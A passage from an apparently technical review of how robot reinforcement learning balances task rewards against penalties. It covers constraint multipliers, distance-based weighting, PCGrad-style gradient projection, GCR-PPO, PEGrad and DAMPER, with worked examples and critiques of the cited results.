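Once the multiplier settles, it acts as a constant penalty weight, so a fixed weight of the same size should in principle favour the same policy. The multiplier's advantage could come from starting at zero, or the nine fixed weights could have missed a narrow range that works. Training PPO again with the multiplier's final value as a fixed weight would help decide between these explanations.

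An energy limit in joules is easier to interpret than a weight, but someone still has to tune it to a value that the robot can meet. The researchers tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules, and 60 gave the best balance between low energy use and stable walking. They raised the limit to 70 and 80 joules for faster walking.

Adding more limits also made training harder. With five limits, including ones on foot speed at contact and on collisions between the robot's own limbs, episodes became much shorter, and no algorithm met the collision limit. The researchers suggest that a humanoid has fewer workable movements than a four-legged robot, and that one critic has difficulty learning costs of very different sizes.

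#### Setting the weights from the distance to the limit

A multiplier needs several updates to grow, and a heavy robot can fall in the meantime. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* avoids this delay by calculating the weights directly from how close the robot is to its limits. For a single penalty with an estimated value $c$ and a limit $\tau$, the weights are

$$w_{\text{penalty}} = \min\bigl(1,\,(c/\tau)^2\bigr), \qquad w_{\text{task}} = 1 - w_{\text{penalty}}.$$

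If the limit on sideways tilt is 0.2 radians, a tilt of 0.1 radians gives the penalty a weight of 0.25 and the task a weight of 0.75. At 0.2 radians, the task weight is zero and the robot learns only to tilt less.

The researchers compared this rule with other methods on a simulated 60 kg four-legged robot, repeating each at least ten times. Robots trained with the rule reached 0.6 metres per second and exceeded the tilt limits once in 50,000 time steps. A fixed penalty and a method that trains only on the penalty after a violation also kept the robot almost entirely within its limits, but the robot reached only about 0.3 metres per second. With an ordinary multiplier, the robot tilted by up to about 20°, and its estimated probability of breaking the limits was 0.02.

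A physical robot of the same weight then learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. It did not fall in any of five trials and reached 0.3 metres per second after 250 episodes. These robots used a controller that produces rhythmic leg movements, which makes walking much easier to learn than with an ordinary network. With PPO and an ordinary network, a simulated one-legged hopper travelled 20% further and used 57% less torque than with its standard reward, but the rule did not reliably prevent falls.

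An agent trained with this rule never has fixed reward weights. On the four-legged robot, the weights rise and fall within every stride as the body tilts. The penalty already counts at half the limit, so the resulting gait may not be the fastest that the limit allows. The variation within a stride can repeat identically under a policy that no longer changes, so it is not drift. Drift can still occur from one episode to the next. Around episode 220, the physical robot began to rock. The rule then increased the penalty weights, which corrected the drift over the next five episodes as the robot slowed slightly and steadied itself.

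## Removing the conflict from the gradients

A designer can also keep the weights fixed and edit the gradients before adding them up. When the penalty's gradient points partly against the task's, the training software removes the opposing part by projecting the penalty's gradient onto the plane at right angles to the task's.

The best-known method of this kind is PCGrad. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, developed it for networks that learn several tasks at once. If $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative, PCGrad replaces the two gradients with

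$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\,g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2}\,g_1,$$

and follows their sum. It does not change gradients that agree.

### Projecting two opposed gradients

If two gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.9, as in Illustration 1, PCGrad turns them into $g_1 + 0.9g_2$ and $g_2 + 0.9g_1$, which add up to $1.9\,(g_1 + g_2)$. The update points in the same direction as the plain sum but is 1.9 times as long. Adam rescales steps, so it would undo most of a steady increase like this.

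If the task has priority, the software can project only the penalty gradient. The update is $1.9g_1 + g_2$, and the task improves at a rate of 1, as fast as it would without the penalty. The penalty term still gets worse, but a little more slowly than if the robot followed the task gradient alone.

| Update | Rate of change of task term | Rate of change of penalty term |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +0.10 | +0.10 |
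| Both gradients projected | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Only the penalty gradient projected | +1.00 | −0.71 |
| Task gradient alone | +1.00 | −0.90 |

Symmetric projection changes the direction of the summed gradient when the two gradients differ in length. Suppose $g_1$ has length 1, $g_2$ has length 10, and the cosine is still −0.9. Following the plain sum worsens the first term at a rate of 8 and improves the second at a rate of 91. PCGrad multiplies $g_1$ by 10 and $g_2$ by 1.09 before adding them, so both terms improve, at rates of 0.19 and 19.

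All these updates are weighted sums of the original gradients. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad always amounts to multiplying each gradient by a factor that can change from step to step. Projecting only the penalty gradient in the example gives the same direction as weights of 0.66 and 0.34. Some choice of weights could therefore produce any direction that projection finds, but projection chooses new weights at every step from the gradients' current angle and lengths.

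### Where training ends

These changing weights can alter the final policy. In Illustration 2, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions everywhere between the peaks at −1 and 1, so symmetric projection removes both completely. A policy that starts at 0.9 stays there instead of moving to 0, the best compromise at equal weights. Yu and colleagues prove that with two convex (bowl-shaped) losses, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the summed losses or at a point where the cosine between the gradients is exactly −1. They argue that noise in small batches makes exact opposition unlikely in practice.

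If the software projects only the penalty gradient, the policy in Illustration 2 moves all the way to the task's peak, as if there were no penalty. The penalty still affects behavior that the task doesn't determine. In Illustration 4, the arm would reach with full accuracy and still learn the preferred elbow posture, though as slowly as before.

Giving the task priority over the penalty replaces the weighted sum with a different goal, which is to reduce the penalty only as far as this doesn't worsen task performance. A designer who would give up 1% of speed to halve energy use cannot express that preference through priority alone.

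Priority also only partly protects a robot that has not yet learned its task. The robot in the earlier example starts by trying half the time and succeeds in 2% of attempts, with a penalty of 0.5 per attempt. With the plain sum, the parameter that controls how often it tries falls at a rate of 0.075, and the parameter that controls its skill rises at 0.098. Projecting the penalty gradient slows the fall to 0.049 and speeds up the rise to 0.149, so the robot learns faster but still tries less and less often at first.

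This calculation uses exact gradients, but training uses estimates. If a batch contains no successes, the estimated task gradient is mostly noise, so its direction is close to random. Removing one random direction from the penalty gradient changes it very little when the network has thousands of parameters.

### When projection should help

Yu and colleagues blame a combination of conflict, very different gradient lengths and strong curvature, which they call the "tragic triad", rather than conflict alone. The longer gradient dominates the sum, and because of the curvature, a full step improves that gradient's task less, and harms the other task more, than the gradient predicts.

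They prove that one PCGrad step lowers the total loss at least as much as an ordinary step if the curvature and step size are large enough and

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) \le -\frac{2\,\lVert g_1 \rVert \lVert g_2 \rVert}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert g_2 \rVert^2}.$$

For gradients of equal length, the right-hand side is −1, so only exactly opposite gradients satisfy the condition. At a cosine of −0.9, one gradient must be at least 1.6 times as long as the other. If one is ten times as long as the other, a cosine of −0.2 is enough.

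Several related methods treat conflict differently:

- A-GEM projected only one of two gradients as early as 2019, to protect what a network had already learned while it trained on a new task, according to *CORD* (2026).
- GradDrop compares gradients entry by entry and randomly removes entries whose signs disagree.
- Gradient Vaccine also adjusts gradients that already agree, to align them more closely, as *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024) explains.
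- CAGrad balances the average improvement against that of the task that improves least. The paper that introduced it, *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its success depends on projecting in random order.

### GCR-PPO step by step

Munn and colleagues adapted PCGrad to rewards with many terms. Their method, GCR-PPO, changes PPO's policy update as follows:

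1. The critic has one output per reward term.
2. The software calculates a separate advantage for each term and subtracts that term's average. It then divides all the advantages by one shared number, the standard deviation of their sum. The shared scale preserves the proportions that the designer's weights created.
3. PPO's limit on probability changes applies to each term separately, which yields one policy gradient per term.
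4. When a task gradient and a penalty gradient conflict, the software projects only the penalty gradient. When two task gradients or two penalty gradients conflict, it projects both.
5. The software adds up the resulting gradients and passes the sum to the optimiser.

With one task term and one penalty term, the penalty cannot slow progress on the task if the step along this direction is small enough. Fang and colleagues, who use the same formula for language models, note that this guarantee applies to the direction before the optimiser changes it. The guarantee also weakens when task terms conflict, because projecting a penalty gradient to remove its conflict with one task gradient can make it conflict with another.

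### Results on robots

Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 Isaac Lab tasks, using ten seeds for each. They measured the difference in final reward as a percentage of the two methods' average, so a final reward 2.3 times PPO's counts as a gain of about 80%.

GCR-PPO scored higher on 10 of the 13 tasks, with an average gain of 4.6%. Four gains were statistically significant, as was one loss of 1.4% on a four-legged robot walking over rough ground. Gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicting pairs of reward terms (rank correlation 0.74).

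Tests of GCR-PPO also included new tasks, made by adding rewards for particular styles of movement to a humanoid running task and a humanoid ball-throwing task. Each added reward gave a fixed bonus when a quantity, such as hip height or energy use, stayed within a chosen range. GCR-PPO performed better on all 74 variants of the running task, with an average gain of 79.7%. It also performed better on 73 of the 99 throwing variants, but the average gain was only 2.6%.

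They then removed parts of the method:

| Version | Average gain on Isaac Lab tasks | Average gain on custom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate critic outputs, no projection | 2.1% | −12.0% |
| Projection without priority | 4.8% | −17.3% |
| Full GCR-PPO | 4.6% | 41.2% |

Without priority, the method still gained 30.5% on running but lost 65% on throwing, which means it earned about half as much reward as PPO. Priority made no difference on the standard tasks.

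GCR-PPO took up to 54% more training time, or about 47 extra minutes. The projections took almost all of the extra time, and the number of pairs of reward terms that may need them grows with the square of the number of terms.

### How strong is the case for GCR-PPO?

Two tasks account for most of the average gain on Isaac Lab. The gain was 19.2% on the humanoid and 34.2% on the two-legged robot Digit, but averaged 0.6% on the other eleven tasks. Digit's results also varied three times as much between seeds as they did with PPO. The reported probability of winning at least 10 of 13 tasks by chance is 4.6%, but a test that also counts equally lopsided losses gives 9.2%. Of the five significant differences, only the humanoid's would remain significant after correction for 13 comparisons.

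The correlation between conflict and gain is suggestive, but tasks with more conflicting pairs may also be harder or have less well-tuned rewards. The conflict counts also come from GCR-PPO's own training. Among variants of the same custom task, Munn and colleagues found no significant link between conflict and gain. They suggest this is because many of the added goals were impossible to achieve together.

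The comparison also does not separate better optimisation from a change of goal. A higher total reward under the same weights is good evidence that PPO had not found the best policy. But the method gives priority to the task terms, and the total does not show how much this increased energy use or jerk.

Weight tuning affects the comparison in opposite ways on the two sets of tasks. The researchers point out that the Isaac Lab rewards had already been tuned extensively for PPO, which puts GCR-PPO at a disadvantage there. The custom rewards had not been tuned this way, and GCR-PPO made its largest gains on them. The researchers tuned the bonus for random actions for both methods, but they did not try PPO with several penalty weights. Since projecting a penalty gradient has the same effect as changing the weights, PPO with a lighter penalty might have achieved some of the gain on running.

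### The dispute over tuned weights

Research on multi-task networks has faced the same objection. Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad raised performance in multi-task reinforcement learning by more than 30 percentage points. Kurin and colleagues repeated the comparison using SAC on sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks, with a larger replay buffer, a penalty on large policy-network parameters and better reward normalisation. No method significantly beat a plain sum with equal weights. On the 50 tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues suggest that earlier plain sums did badly because the rewards had not been normalised.

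In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also tuned the weights. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, with French making up between 10% and 90% of the training examples. PCGrad and the other methods only reached points on the trade-off curve that training on these fixed mixtures had already reached. In most runs, the weights implied by these methods barely changed during training.

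They also showed that a weak baseline can create an apparent gain. Choosing the learning rate from only three widely spaced values caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. Running more seeds does not correct for this.

This objection may not hold for robot policies. Xin and colleagues point out that no method can beat well-chosen fixed weights when the losses are convex and training converges, but maximizing a robot policy's returns is generally not a convex problem. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that even for linear networks, fixed weights cannot in general reach every Pareto-optimal compromise. Other methods might reach the compromises that fixed weights miss, but the proof does not show that PCGrad does.

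Finding good weights can also take a lot of computation. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) agree in *AutoScale* that well-chosen fixed weights can match or beat the complex methods. They found that such weights tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in length, and they use this pattern to choose weights without a full search.

These studies concern separate tasks that matter equally, whereas a robot's penalties often matter less than its task. They are therefore stronger evidence against symmetric projection than against giving one reward term priority.

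### Newer results from robot control

Large-scale tests with PPO give little support to symmetric projection. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used ten seeds per method. On 50 robot-arm tasks, PCGrad succeeded 59.7% of the time and ordinary PPO 63.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On difficult obstacle courses for a four-legged robot, PCGrad completed 56.0% of the route and PPO 54.5%. In these experiments, tasks conflicted in the critic's gradients but not in the policy's. A version without a critic succeeded 74.5% of the time on the arm tasks.

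Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested PCGrad on reward terms in *One Policy, Many Styles*. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk while following adjustable preferences for energy use, arm swing and three other aspects of style. The task score was 0.76 when they added up the rewards before training the critic, 0.41 when they kept the terms separate until the policy update, and 0.39 when they also applied PCGrad at that stage. With the terms kept separate, however, changing one preference disturbed the other styles less than half as much. In a second simulation framework, where they did not test PCGrad, adding the rewards early or late made little difference to the task score.

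Separate critics may explain part of the benefit in other projects. In *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025), PCGrad and separate critics each reduced the conflict between two behaviours, and a shared critic tended to give too little weight to walking because walking's rewards were smaller. *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026) reports that a humanoid completed 65.2% of its reaches with separate critics and 53.8% with one. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the runs also differed in reward weights and other settings.

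#### Why the size of the penalty gradient matters

Removing the part of a penalty gradient that opposes the task gradient does not limit the size of what remains. If the penalty gradient is 36 times as long as the task gradient and the cosine between them is −0.9, the remaining part, at right angles to the task gradient, is still almost 16 times as long. If the optimiser keeps the total step at a fixed length, the task then improves at only 6% of the speed it would with the task gradient alone.

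For a robot that had to balance and navigate, *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) found that the balance gradient was on average 36 times as long as the navigation gradient when the robot was nearly upright, but about equally long at larger tilts. The gradients conflicted in only 30% of updates, so projection alone would have left the other 70% unchanged.

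*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) introduces PEGrad, which also limits the size of the energy gradient. PEGrad removes the part of the energy gradient parallel to the task gradient, even when the two agree. If the remainder is longer than the task gradient, PEGrad shortens it to the same length. On ten simulated tasks, with three seeds each, robots trained with PEGrad used 64% less energy on average than those trained with standard SAC and performed the tasks about as well.

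They also tested priority projection without a size limit, which is the rule GCR-PPO uses when there is one task term and one penalty term. On all four humanoid tasks, the agent barely used its motors, fell over and earned almost no reward. The researchers suspect that the missing size limit caused this. GCR-PPO did not collapse this way in its own tests, perhaps because those rewards had only light penalties.

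A physical four-legged robot drew 19.7% less current when walking with a policy trained using PEGrad than with one trained using a hand-tuned energy penalty, but slightly more when standing. The researchers had tuned the penalty's weight for the best task reward, so another weight might have saved more energy. Prioritizing some reward terms over others also did not make up for requirements missing from the reward. Without a reward for natural movement, one policy walked on two legs and dragged the others to save torque.

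#### A direct comparison with tuned weights

In *DAMPER*, Ko, Goo and Hong (2026) tested their method with and without projection, a comparison the GCR-PPO study lacks. The method adds a smoothness loss, which penalizes abrupt changes of action, to TD3 and SAC. Projection removes the part of the smoothness gradient that opposes the task gradient, and the method scales the rest relative to the task gradient. On the one-legged Hopper with TD3, the full method achieved a return of 3,078. With the same scaling but no projection, the return was 317, so projection clearly mattered when the smoothness gradient was that strong.

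The researchers trained TD3 with 20 fixed weights on the smoothness loss, from 0.05 to 1. On Hopper, a weight of 0.8 gave a return of 3,338, higher than DAMPER's, but the actions oscillated three times as much. DAMPER produced smoother actions than any fixed weight on five of six tasks. The smoothest fixed-weight policies used weights of 0.8 to 0.95, near the top of the range, so heavier weights might have narrowed the gap. Ko and colleagues found that a single tuned weight often matched or beat specialised smoothing methods with several extra losses.
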